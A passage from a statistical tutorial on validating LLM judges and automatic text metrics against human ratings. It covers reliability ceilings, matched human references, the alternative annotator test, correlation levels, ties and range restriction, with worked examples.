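| 0.474 (quality of answers in Indian languages) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.967 (Tiwari's short answers) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The street scenes come from *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which collected an average of 7.4 ratings per image. That puts the ceiling at 0.737. The study's model correlated with the average rating at 0.262, and dividing by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation of 0.355 with noise-free ratings. Noise in the ratings therefore explains only a small part of the model's low correlation.

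Turning the formula round gives the number of ratings needed for a target reliability $R^*$:

$$k = \frac{R^*(1-R_1)}{R_1(1-R^*)}$$

A ceiling of 0.9 on a metric's correlation with human ratings requires those ratings to have a reliability of 0.81. That takes five ratings per answer when two raters correlate at 0.474 and 27 when they correlate at 0.138. When a single rating is very reliable, the budget is better spent on more answers than on more raters. Researchers can estimate the reliability of a single rating with a small pilot.

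Often no two people have rated all the same answers. One solution is to split each answer's raters at random into two halves, average each half, correlate the two sets of averages, and apply the formula with *k* = 2. Another is a one-way intraclass correlation, which estimates $R_1$ without information about who gave which rating. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, used both methods on items with 8 to 20 ratings each, and the ceilings differed by at most 0.005.

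We can also apply the formula to the therapy notes of Shah and colleagues, using Krippendorff's alpha between two therapists as a rough estimate of $R_1$. For completeness on the 1-to-5 scale, the ceiling is 0.28 for one therapist's ratings and 0.38 for the average of two, so the LLM judges' correlations of 0.23 to 0.34 were about as high as such ratings allow. Under the fine-grained rubric, the ceilings are 0.72 and 0.83, and the judges reached 0.44 to 0.58. Noise in the ratings alone could therefore explain why the judges' correlations were lower on the 1-to-5 scale.

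### How far to trust the ceiling

The estimated ceiling is imprecise when ratings are very noisy. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges on occupational tasks, the average scores from two halves of the raters correlated at only 0.049 across occupations. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.093, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. But the interval for the 0.049 runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.40. Dividing an observed correlation by such an uncertain estimate can give a result above 1. A careful report therefore gives the uncorrected correlation first, then the corrected one with an interval.

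The derivation also assumed that the errors of the metric and the raters were unrelated. If they share a bias, as the judges and therapists may have with fluent prose, the formula counts that bias as true score, which makes the raters look reliable and the metric look accurate. The ceiling reflects how consistent the raters are, so it can be high even when their ratings are wrong.

### Comparing a judge with a person on equal terms

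The other dataset of Mukherjee and colleagues shows how much the choice of human reference matters. Three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. On task quality, the rubric with the most checkable criteria, the average correlation between ratings from two people was 0.474. The average correlation between ratings from an LLM judge and a single person was 0.418 across five judges.

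By Spearman–Brown, the mean of the three people's ratings has a reliability of

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.474}{1 + 2 \times 0.474} = \frac{1.422}{1.948} = 0.730$$

Using the mean of three raters instead of one rater changes only $R_H$ in the attenuation formula, from 0.474 to 0.730. The judges' correlation with the human ratings should therefore rise by a factor of $\sqrt{0.730/0.474} = 1.241$, from 0.418 to 0.519, which is the value Mukherjee and colleagues report.

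The judges' correlation is 0.10 higher with the mean rating because the mean is less noisy than one person's ratings. Comparing 0.519, the judges' correlation with the mean, with 0.474, the correlation between two people, would therefore wrongly suggest that LLM judges follow human opinion better than people do.

A matched reference removes this advantage by scoring the judge and a person against the same human target. Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one rater and compare both that rater and the judge with the mean of the other two. They report the results as angles whose cosines are correlations, 60.7° for the judges and 56.4° for the held-out person. Converted back, these are 0.49 and 0.55:

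| Human reference | LLM judges | A person |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Mean of two raters | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Mean of three raters | 0.519 | 0.59 (predicted for a fourth person) |

In every row, the judges' correlation is about 88% of the person's. The formula predicts this, because the reliability of the reference multiplies both figures equally and cancels out of the ratio. The comparison is therefore fair within any row, but not when the judges' figure comes from one row and the person's from another.

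The opposite error is to correlate a person's ratings with a mean that includes them, which makes the result too high. With these three raters it would be about 0.81, and the judges would look very poor by comparison.

A metric can exceed the human–human correlation, although studies often describe that correlation as an upper limit. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of people speaking a second language. A single rating had a reliability of 0.371 and the mean of all 80 had 0.979, so a perfect metric could correlate with the mean at 0.99. A single trained rater would be expected to reach only $\sqrt{0.371 \times 0.979} = 0.60$, and the measured correlation was 0.62. An automatic scorer at 0.75 would beat the typical rater but remain far below the limit. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender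 into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also separates the level of a typical held-out rater from the limit for an ideal model. Validation studies should report both the typical rater's correlation and the limit for an ideal metric.

### How high is high enough

No fixed correlation marks a metric as good enough. The review of LLM judges in healthcare by Li and colleagues found 13 studies that reported a correlation with experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Ten were Pearson correlations and three were Spearman. The highest correlations included those for clinical skills scores, and the lowest were mostly for open-ended counselling and clinical text graded on several dimensions at once.

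The median of 0.69 would be excellent against the three raters in the Indian-language dataset, where a fourth person would reach about 0.59, but poor against Tiwari's nine raters, whose scores were far less noisy. The choice of reference can also change how well a single judge appears to perform. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

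### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the threshold with a direct comparison between the judge and each human rater. Their test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 answers that they have rated. It works as follows:

1. Hold out one rater. For each answer, measure how close the judge's score is to the remaining raters' scores, and how close the held-out rater's score is. For categories, closeness is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the root mean squared difference, with smaller meaning closer.
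2. Count the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the held-out rater, $p_{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge, $p_{\text{rater}}$. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $p_{\text{judge}} > p_{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$ with a paired t-test. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
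4. Repeat for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The size of the allowance can decide whether the judge wins. Suppose that over 100 answers the judge is closer on 25, the held-out rater is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Then $p_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.70 and $p_{\text{rater}}$ is 0.75. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.2 (one-sided *p* of about 0.02 before correction), even though the rater was closer more often, but not with an allowance of 0.1. Passing therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a typical rater.

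The results on older models, from 2024, show why a correlation threshold fails:

| Task | Human–human correlation | Judge | Judge's correlation with people | Share of raters beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of prompts | 0.41 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Quality of news summaries | 0.74 | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0 |
| Features of skin lesions | 0.77 | GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0 |
| Features of skin lesions | 0.77 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 1.00 |

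A correlation of 0.46 was enough for prompts, where people barely agreed, and 0.67 was not enough for skin lesions, where they agreed well.

The test can favor a judge that ranks answers poorly. On the news summaries, Mistral 7B was at least as close as a human rater more often than any other judge, though its correlation with people was only 0.12. GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.54, did worse on closeness. Calderon and colleagues attribute this result partly to an uneven spread of ratings. When most answers get similar scores, a judge can stay close to the raters by giving a typical score, without telling good answers from bad ones. The test should therefore supplement the metric–human correlation rather than replace it.

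It also requires the same people to rate the whole set, which rules out much crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet this requirement. Their newer test draws at least three human ratings for each answer, replaces one with the judge's score, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the panels with and without the judge, repeating this on resampled answers. By default, a judge passes if it raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by significantly less than about 10%, and this limit is lower for larger panels.

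Across 18 models, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The count rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, but this is probably optimistic because the best prompt was chosen from several attempts. About 100 answers were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise using it only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the raters share little opinion for a judge to preserve.

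### Answers on which people disagree

An overall figure can also hide where a judge fails. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, argue that uncertain human labels make a machine look as good as a person. They used a dataset in which five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the human majority label with the label from Claude 3 Sonnet. The figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha:

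| Items | People with one another | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall the judge seems to match people, but its advantage comes entirely from the items that people dispute. On the clear items, it makes mistakes that none of the five people made. Elangovan and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a labeller that chose at random. If two people disagree about an item, a third label can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

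The table compares people with one another in pairs but compares the judge with a majority, so the two comparisons use different references. The 1.00 for unanimous items was guaranteed, because the researchers selected those items for perfect agreement.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* keeps the grouping by agreement and deals with both problems. It covers human ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and the readability of code. Within each group of items, it measures how well the judge agrees with the median human rating, and compares that with how well a held-out person agrees with the median of the other raters. For readability, which nine students had rated, the judge Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median rating, above the 0.23 among the students. But held-out students reached 0.40 with the median of the others, so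 the judge did worse than they did, although the difference was not statistically significant with 124 items.

Even with the reference matched, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43 on the code summaries with the most disputed content ratings. But a summary counts as disputed because its raters gave scores far apart, so any one of them will match the others badly. To measure this effect, the researchers set one rater aside, used the disagreement between the other two to pick out disputed summaries, and scored the rater they had set aside as if that person were the judge. This human judge led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30, so its lead was not evidence of superhuman judgement.

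The same selection effect exaggerates how badly judges do on clear items. When only the other raters decided which commit messages were clear, a held-out person's alpha on those messages was 0.93 for how well the message described the change and 0.76 for how well it explained the reason, instead of 1. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both, but the gap was smaller than it first appeared. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent improvement over the older judges.

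A validation should report the judge and a held-out person side by side for both clear and disputed answers, and people should stay involved in grading the disputed ones. Results from small groups need caution, such as those from the most disputed group in the readability data, which had only nine snippets.

### When a model fills the human column

Researchers sometimes save money by using a strong LLM's ratings in place of human ratings and correlating other metrics with them (the section on question types includes a study that used a model as grader). The result is a correlation between metrics, even if it is reported as a correlation with human ratings.

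The calculations in this section then overstate the quality of the ratings. In the sentence-pair experiment, repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet had an alpha of 0.96, compared with 0.70 for people. Treated as a reliability, 0.96 gives a correlation ceiling of 0.98, which suggests almost perfect data. But Elangovan and colleagues point out that people's errors tend to be random while a model's tend to be systematic. A model that misreads a clause of the rubric will misread it on every run, so averaging the runs will not remove the error.

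Worse, a metric gets a higher correlation when it makes the same mistakes as the reference. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may overlook errors in text written by a model from its own family, because the two models can share training data and gaps in knowledge. Using a judge from that family as the reference would pass this blind spot on to every metric validated against it. In the Indian-language data, the judges correlated at 0.530 with one another on task quality but at 0.418 with a person, so using one of them as the reference would have made the others look better, and without human ratings nobody could have noticed.

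Passing the alternative annotator test does not solve this problem. The test checks whether a judge could replace one member of a panel on one task, and a panel's average is a much better reference than one member. A judge can also pass on a whole dataset but fail on part of it. In the skin-lesion data, all the judges passed on colour-related aspects but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

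If a study can't afford human ratings for every answer, people should rate a random subset, and the metric–human correlation should be computed on that subset alone. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used models to grade its participants' work and classify their messages, and compared both with human judgments on a sample. GPT-5's grades correlated with human grades about as well as human grades correlated with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the messages as collaborative or directive, and its agreement with people was only fair, whereas people agreed moderately with each other.

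## Choosing the unit of comparison and the correlation coefficient

Each answer has a human rating and a metric score. Researchers can correlate the two across individual answers, or average each system's ratings and scores first and correlate the averages. The same data can give a correlation of 0.10 by one method and 0.92 by the other, so readers need to know which method produced a reported correlation to interpret it.

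### Item level and system level

Item-level correlation treats each answer as a data point. It shows whether a metric can tell good answers from bad ones, which matters for grading single answers, filtering out weak ones or choosing among drafts. System-level correlation treats each system as a data point and compares its average metric score with its average human rating. It shows whether a metric puts systems in the right order. Wei points out that researchers rely on this ordering when they compare average scores to choose model designs and settings.

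An item-level study involves a further choice, because the answers come from several systems and several questions. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four groupings for *N* systems that each answered the same *M* questions:

| Grouping | Calculation | Use it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One correlation over all *N* × *M* answers | Scoring any answer on a common scale |
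| Within question | One correlation over the *N* answers to each question, then the average over questions | Choosing the best of several answers to one question |
| Within system | One correlation over the *M* answers from each system, then the average over systems | Finding the weak answers of one system |
| System level | One correlation over the *N* pairs of system averages | Ranking systems |

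They call these the global, input, item and system levels, so "item level" in a paper can mean correlation within one system. Some studies don't report which grouping they used.

### Why averaging raises the correlation

Suppose that a metric and the human ratings have only one thing in common, which is that both respond to how good a system is overall. For system *i* and question *j*,

$$H_{ij} = S_i + e_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = S_i + f_{ij}$$

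Here $S_i$ is the quality of system $i$, with variance 0.1 across systems, and $e_{ij}$ and $f_{ij}$ are independent noise, each with variance 0.9. The pooled item-level correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10.

Averaging over *n* questions leaves $S_i$ alone and divides the variance of the noise by *n*, so the system-level correlation is

$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/n}$$

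With 100 questions per system, this is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92.

| Questions per system | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-level correlation | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The noise in the human ratings can come from real differences in quality between one system's answers, not just from rater error. In this example the metric misses those differences completely, so its correlation with the ratings within any one system is 0. It ranks systems well but doesn't help in deciding which of a system's answers to send back. The same arithmetic helps explain how Song and colleagues' three judges could correlate at 0.99 over models but only 0.72 over single answers.

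Averaging scores over questions reduces random noise but not bias. Suppose the metric also gives some systems higher scores for a reason unrelated to quality, such as longer answers, and that this bias has a variance of 0.1 across systems. The item-level correlation falls only from 0.100 to 0.095, but the system-level correlation over 100 questions falls from 0.92 to 0.66. Using 1,000 questions raises it only to 0.70. The item-level correlation can therefore barely change when a metric becomes much worse at ranking systems.

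BLEU is the best-known example of a metric that correlates with human ratings much better over systems than over segments (a segment is a sentence or short passage, the item in translation studies). In the 2018 results that Wei cites for translation into English, its correlation was above 0.9 over systems and below 0.5 over single segments. Wei sorted an earlier set of Chinese-to-English translations into thirds by human score. BLEU gave the bad and average thirds similar scores and separated only the good third, mainly translations that nearly matched the reference. That is enough to rank systems, since better systems produce more near-matches.

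The gap can also change which metric comes out best. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report the yearly comparison of metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Their figures are measures of accuracy, explained below, averaged over 14 language pairs:

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
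| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as a judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of word vectors, like BERTScore) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest score at the system level but was in the 18th group at the segment level, where YiSi-1 came first. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older metrics surprising and mention harder and longer source texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages as possible causes. A year earlier, however, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) found that the two levels ranked the metrics in much the same order.

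System-level correlations also use very few data points, one per system. By the Fisher approximation, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.97 with 16 systems, and about 0.33 to 0.99 with 6. Adding questions makes each system's average more precise but doesn't add data points.

### When the metric supplements human ratings

A good system-level correlation suggests that a metric can rank systems without human ratings, but it doesn't show that the metric would help a study that also has them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, consider a design in which people rate some of the outputs of two systems and the metric scores many more. Prediction-powered inference uses the rated outputs to correct the metric's bias, so the estimated difference between the systems is right on average.

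The share of human ratings that this design saves is approximately

$$\mathrm{Corr}\left(H_1 - H_2,\; M_1 - M_2\right)^2$$

where $H_1 - H_2$ is the difference between the two systems' human ratings on a question, $M_1 - M_2$ is the difference between their metric scores, and the correlation runs over questions. The formula assumes that the outputs without human ratings far outnumber those with them. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% of the ratings, and so does a correlation of −0.63, because squaring removes the sign.

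The metric in the variance example would not reduce the number of human ratings needed. Any two systems differ in quality by the same amount on every question, and the rest of the difference in their scores is independent noise, so the metric's score differences don't correlate with the human ones across questions. A team that wants to reduce its rating budget should therefore check this correlation, even if the system-level correlation is 0.92.

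### Outliers and curved relations

One very bad system can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. In this invented example, the metric orders systems A to E slightly worse than chance would, and F is far below the others on both scales:

| System | Average human rating | Average metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 |
| B | 71 | 74 |
| C | 72 | 70 |
| D | 73 | 73 |
| E | 74 | 71 |
| F | 40 | 40 |

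| Coefficient | Systems A to E | Systems A to F |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.30 | 0.98 |
| Spearman | −0.30 | 0.26 |
| Kendall | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The rank coefficients rise too, because F is one more system that the metric places correctly, but they ignore how far F is from the others. Freitag and colleagues had a similar outlier in 2024. Their raters marked errors in each translation, with heavier penalties for serious ones. On English-to-German translation, a system called MSLC averaged 13.46 penalty points, while the next worst system averaged 5.07 and the best 1.58. Freitag and colleagues removed MSLC before computing any results. A study that removes an outlier should say so and report the results with and without it.

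Pearson also drops when the relation is curved. If people rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a metric scores them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, Spearman and Kendall are both 1 but Pearson is 0.93. The lower figure is a fair penalty if the metric's users treat a gain of two points as the same improvement anywhere on the scale, since the curve would mislead them, but not if they only rank answers.

The choice of correlation coefficient can change which metric ranks higher. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert scores for 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. BERTScore had a higher Pearson correlation than COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations (0.75 against 0.60), but a lower Spearman correlation (0.43 against 0.51). A few very bad translations far from the rest would raise Pearson well above Spearman,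 as system F did, though other patterns could too. The intervals for the two metrics overlap on both coefficients, so 60 translations are too few to say which metric is better.

### Ties

Human ratings tie often, because raters choose from a few levels. In SummEval, three raters scored each summary from 1 to 5, so their average can take only 13 values. BLEU or BERTScore, with many decimal places, rarely gives two different texts the same score. Software usually computes a version of Kendall's coefficient called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

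$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_H)(P - T_M)}}$$

where *C* and *D* count concordant and discordant pairs, *P* counts all pairs, and $T_H$ and $T_M$ count the pairs tied in the human ratings and in the metric's scores. Spearman gives tied answers the average of the ranks they share. The shortcut formula based on squared rank differences is then no longer exact, and the researcher should compute Pearson on the ranks instead.

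Tau-b gives a metric no credit for recognising that two answers are equally good. The translation tasks use tie-calibrated accuracy, which does. It sets a threshold for each metric, treats smaller score differences as ties, and measures the share of pairs on which the metric and people agree about which answer is better or agree that there is a tie. Whether a human tie can be trusted to mean equal quality depends on the rubric. Gao, Hu and colleagues contrast detailed error marking, where equal scores are informative, with a 1-to-5 scale, where two answers rated 3 may still differ in quality.

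When many pairs are tied, a useless metric can get a respectable accuracy. Freitag and colleagues included a baseline that uses only the source sentence. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it is right exactly when people tied the pair. On English-to-Spanish translation, its accuracy was 0.680, the same as BLEU's, and the best metric reached 0.689. On English-to-German, the baseline had 0.429 and the best metric 0.542. An accuracy figure for single answers needs such a baseline for comparison.

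Tie-calibrated accuracy also ignores the size of the differences, so it penalizes misranking a superb answer and a terrible one as much as misranking two similar ones. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes correlating the differences in score between translations of the same segment, which takes the size of each difference into account.

### Near-equal systems

Exact ties are very rare among system averages, but near-ties are common. Pairwise accuracy, which is closely related to Kendall's tau, is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. If people can hardly separate two systems, their order in the human ratings is close to random, so whether the metric matches it is largely chance.

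*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced soft pairwise accuracy to deal with this. For each pair of systems, the researcher tests whether one is better than the other, once with the human ratings and once with the metric's scores. The two tests give *p*-values $p^H$ and $p^M$ (for the same direction), and the measure averages over all pairs:

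$$\mathrm{SPA} = 1 - \frac{1}{N(N-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\left|p^H_{ij} - p^M_{ij}\right|$$

Suppose two systems are nearly equal, with a *p*-value of 0.45 from human ratings and 0.55 from the metric. The metric ranks them in the wrong order, so ordinary pairwise accuracy is 0 for the pair, while soft pairwise accuracy is 0.90. If the human ratings gave strong evidence that one system was better (0.01) and the metric gave equally strong evidence for the other (0.99), soft pairwise accuracy would be 0.02.

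The paper found that soft pairwise accuracy was more stable than the ordinary version when it removed systems or human ratings. When Lavie and colleagues computed both in 2025, no metric's score differed by more than 0.033 between the two versions, but soft pairwise accuracy sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups and the ordinary version sorted them into 10.

### Constant offsets

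A metric that scores every answer one point below the human rating still has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the human ratings. A constant offset doesn't change Spearman, Kendall or the accuracy measures either.

A constant offset between metric and human scores matters when someone applies a cut-off. Suppose people rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 3 is a pass. If the metric scores each answer one point lower, it passes two answers instead of three. A study of a metric that will grade answers should report the average difference between metric and human scores for each system, alongside the correlation. If the metric scores only one system a point too low, it favours the others and can change the ranking.

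### Twelve measures on the same metrics

Gao, Hu and colleagues combined their four groupings with the three coefficients to get 12 correlation measures. They applied these measures to 32 automatic metrics, 18 of which were versions of an LLM judge built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. The human ratings came from six datasets of summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data, which they split into 30 parts. On SummEval, no two measures ranked the 32 metrics identically, and changing the grouping changed the ranking more than changing the coefficient did. The other datasets gave similar results.

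They then tested how stable each measure was. They split the questions at random into halves, ranked the metrics on each half, and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings, repeating this 1,000 times. The averages over all 30 parts were:

| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| Within question | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Within system | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
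| System level | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.486 |

Pooled Pearson was also best at finding significant differences between metrics, and system-level Kendall was worst. The low system-level figures are unsurprising, since each dataset covered only 5 to 16 systems. Five systems make ten pairs, so if no systems are tied, Kendall's tau can take only 11 values, and some of the 32 metrics must get the same one.

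These results are a weak reason to prefer pooled Pearson. A measure can rank metrics the same way every time and still reward the wrong thing, such as a metric's ability to detect hard questions (see the section on question types). Pooled Pearson is also sensitive to outliers.

They also found that as the number of runs averaged for each LLM judge grew, the judges' correlation with human ratings kept rising on the pooled, within-question and within-system versions of Pearson and Spearman. It stayed almost flat on Kendall's tau and on the system-level measures. A judge that scores an answer once from 1 to 5 can give only five different scores, while averaging ten runs allows many more. Researchers who compare two judges by item-level Pearson or Spearman should therefore use the same number of runs for both.

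### What the machine translation tasks use

WMT has run its metrics task since 2008 and has changed its measure several times. In 2019, Wei described an emerging consensus for using Pearson at both levels. Its supporters said that it was more sensitive than rank coefficients, that its values could be compared across test settings, and that there was a good test for the difference between two metrics' correlations. The 2022 edition averaged 201 separate results, and the 2023 edition averaged ten, which came from pairwise accuracy and Pearson.

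Freitag and colleagues dropped Pearson correlation in 2024 because developers mostly use metrics to rank systems or to rank several translations of the same segment, and neither use requires the metric to reproduce the human score. They used soft pairwise accuracy to evaluate how well metrics rank systems, and tie-calibrated accuracy, computed within each segment, to evaluate how well they rank translations. Lavie and colleagues kept both measures in 2025, adding that Pearson assumes a constant slope between metric and human scores and that outliers can distort the coefficient.

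The 2026 task shifted its main emphasis from scoring translations to marking the errors in each one. The main measure was how well the passages that participants marked overlapped with those that human annotators had marked (WMT, 2026). Scoring segments became the second task.

These choices suit a field that mostly uses metrics for ranking. A study that uses the scores themselves, for example to decide whether an answer passes, still needs the Pearson correlation, an agreement statistic and the average difference between metric and human scores.

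### How the mix of answers changes the correlation

A metric's correlation with people also depends on which answers the researchers include. In the variance example, the item-level correlation is $v/(v + 0.9)$, where *v* is the variance in quality that the metric and the ratings share. Adding some terrible answers and some excellent ones raises *v* without changing the metric's score for any answer. The correlation is 0.10 when *v* is 0.1, 0.50 when *v* is 0.9, and 0.80 when *v* is 3.6. A fall in correlation because the scores cover a narrow range is called range restriction.

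If a second metric follows the same model with its own independent noise, its correlation with the first metric is also $v/(v + 0.9)$. A wide mix of good and bad systems therefore raises both metric–metric and metric–human correlations. Two metrics may agree closely on such a mix only because both score competent answers above gibberish.

Two studies of summarisation metrics reached different conclusions about this. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, worried that researchers had validated metrics on summaries from 2008 and 2009 that were mediocre by later standards. To get better ones, Peyrard used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters summaries and keeps the highest-scoring, to optimise each of five metrics in turn. The top group contained every summary that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric.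 These are some of the values of Kendall's tau between metrics, averaged over topics:

| Pair of metrics | Whole range | Older summaries with human ratings | Top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 (both compare pairs of adjacent words) | 0.871 | 0.887 | 0.284 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.708 | 0.532 | −0.187 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.647 | 0.492 | −0.274 |

Peyrard concluded that metrics disagree strongly about high-scoring summaries and that only human ratings of such summaries could show which metric to trust. On the older summaries, the five metrics had a tau of only 0.35 to 0.40 with people's overall ratings, so even there, the metrics' agreement with one another did not imply equally close agreement with people.

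Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, argued that the width of the range was responsible. They cut the scoring range for each document into three equal parts and computed tau within each. Three of the results were:

| Pair of metrics | Dataset | Whole range | Low third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail news | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
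| BERTScore and ROUGE-L | 2008–2009 summaries | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail news | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Agreement between metrics fell in every third, and on the older data BERTScore and ROUGE-L agreed least about the worst summaries. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, agreed closely with ROUGE-L throughout because the two measure nearly the same thing. Metrics also agreed more when a good summary was easy to build from the document's own sentences, and less when the reference used words that the document didn't contain.

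Bhandari and colleagues re-examined a second piece of Peyrard's evidence. Peyrard had taken the summaries that beat a given summary on at least one metric and calculated the share that beat it on every metric. This share fell as the given summary improved. When Bhandari and colleagues replaced the metric scores with random numbers, the share fell in the same way, so the fall is not evidence about real metrics.

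Peyrard anticipated the objection about width. The top group covered 38% of the scoring range and the older summaries covered 35%, yet the metrics agreed well on the older summaries. A likely reason for the difference is that Peyrard chose the top group by keeping summaries that did well on at least one metric. If we roll two dice many times and keep only the rolls with at least one six, the two numbers have a correlation of −0.59 even though the dice are independent, because any number below six on one die must be paired with a six on the other. The same effect could account for some of the negative correlations in Peyrard's top group.

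Bhandari and colleagues' method has a related weakness. They sorted summaries by their average score over all the metrics, and among summaries with the same average, a high score on one metric has to go with a lower score on another. Both studies therefore probably understate how well metrics agree within a narrow range. Narrowing the range still lowers correlations because of how they are calculated, and this affects correlations with human ratings too. Peyrard cites work from 2013 in which the correlation between ROUGE and human judgements fell when the researchers looked only at the best systems.

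A standard formula estimates the size of the effect. If a metric correlates at *r* over a wide mix, and the human ratings in the narrower set have *u* times the standard deviation, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A metric with a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings over a wide mix of answers would drop to about 0.55 on answers whose ratings have half the spread, and to 0.32 on answers with a quarter of it. These figures assume a straight-line relation with the same scatter everywhere, and a narrower set that the researcher selected by human rating. Because the correlation depends on the spread, two validation studies can report very different correlations for equally good metrics, and metrics can be compared fairly only on the same answers.

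Wei's advice to include both weak and strong systems still holds, because including them shows how a metric behaves across the range of quality. The study should also report the standard deviation of the human ratings and repeat the correlation on answers as close in quality as those the metric will have to separate in use. Sorting answers into bands by human rating avoids the trade-off between metrics that affected both summarisation studies. With enough raters, the study can use one group's ratings to define the bands and another group's to compute the correlation. Then a rating that is too high by chance and puts an answer in the top band doesn't also affect the correlation.

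## Computing the correlation separately for each question type

Most test sets mix question types, such as yes-or-no questions, requests for a number and requests for an explanation. If a researcher computes one correlation over the whole mix, a metric that fails on one type can still look good. Eight invented answers are enough to show this:

| Question type | Metric scores | Human ratings | Pearson correlation |
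|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Four long answers | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | −1 |
| All eight pooled | | | 0.77 |

Among the long answers, the metric gives its highest score to the answer that people liked least. Someone who saw only the correlation of 0.77 would probably use the metric on both question types.

The 0.77 comes mainly from the short answers. The numerator of Pearson's *r* is the sum, over all eight answers, of the products of the differences from the two means, which is 0.875. The short answers contribute 1.0, the long answers −0.05, and the difference between the two types' averages −0.075. The short answers' contribution is twenty times the size of the long answers' because their scores run from 0 to 1, while the long answers' scores span only 0.3. Pooling therefore gives the most weight to the type with the widest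 spread, even if another type matters more.

Subtracting each type's own averages before pooling doesn't solve the problem. It removes the −0.075 but leaves the unequal spreads, and the correlation rises to 0.90.

### Other ways that pooling misleads

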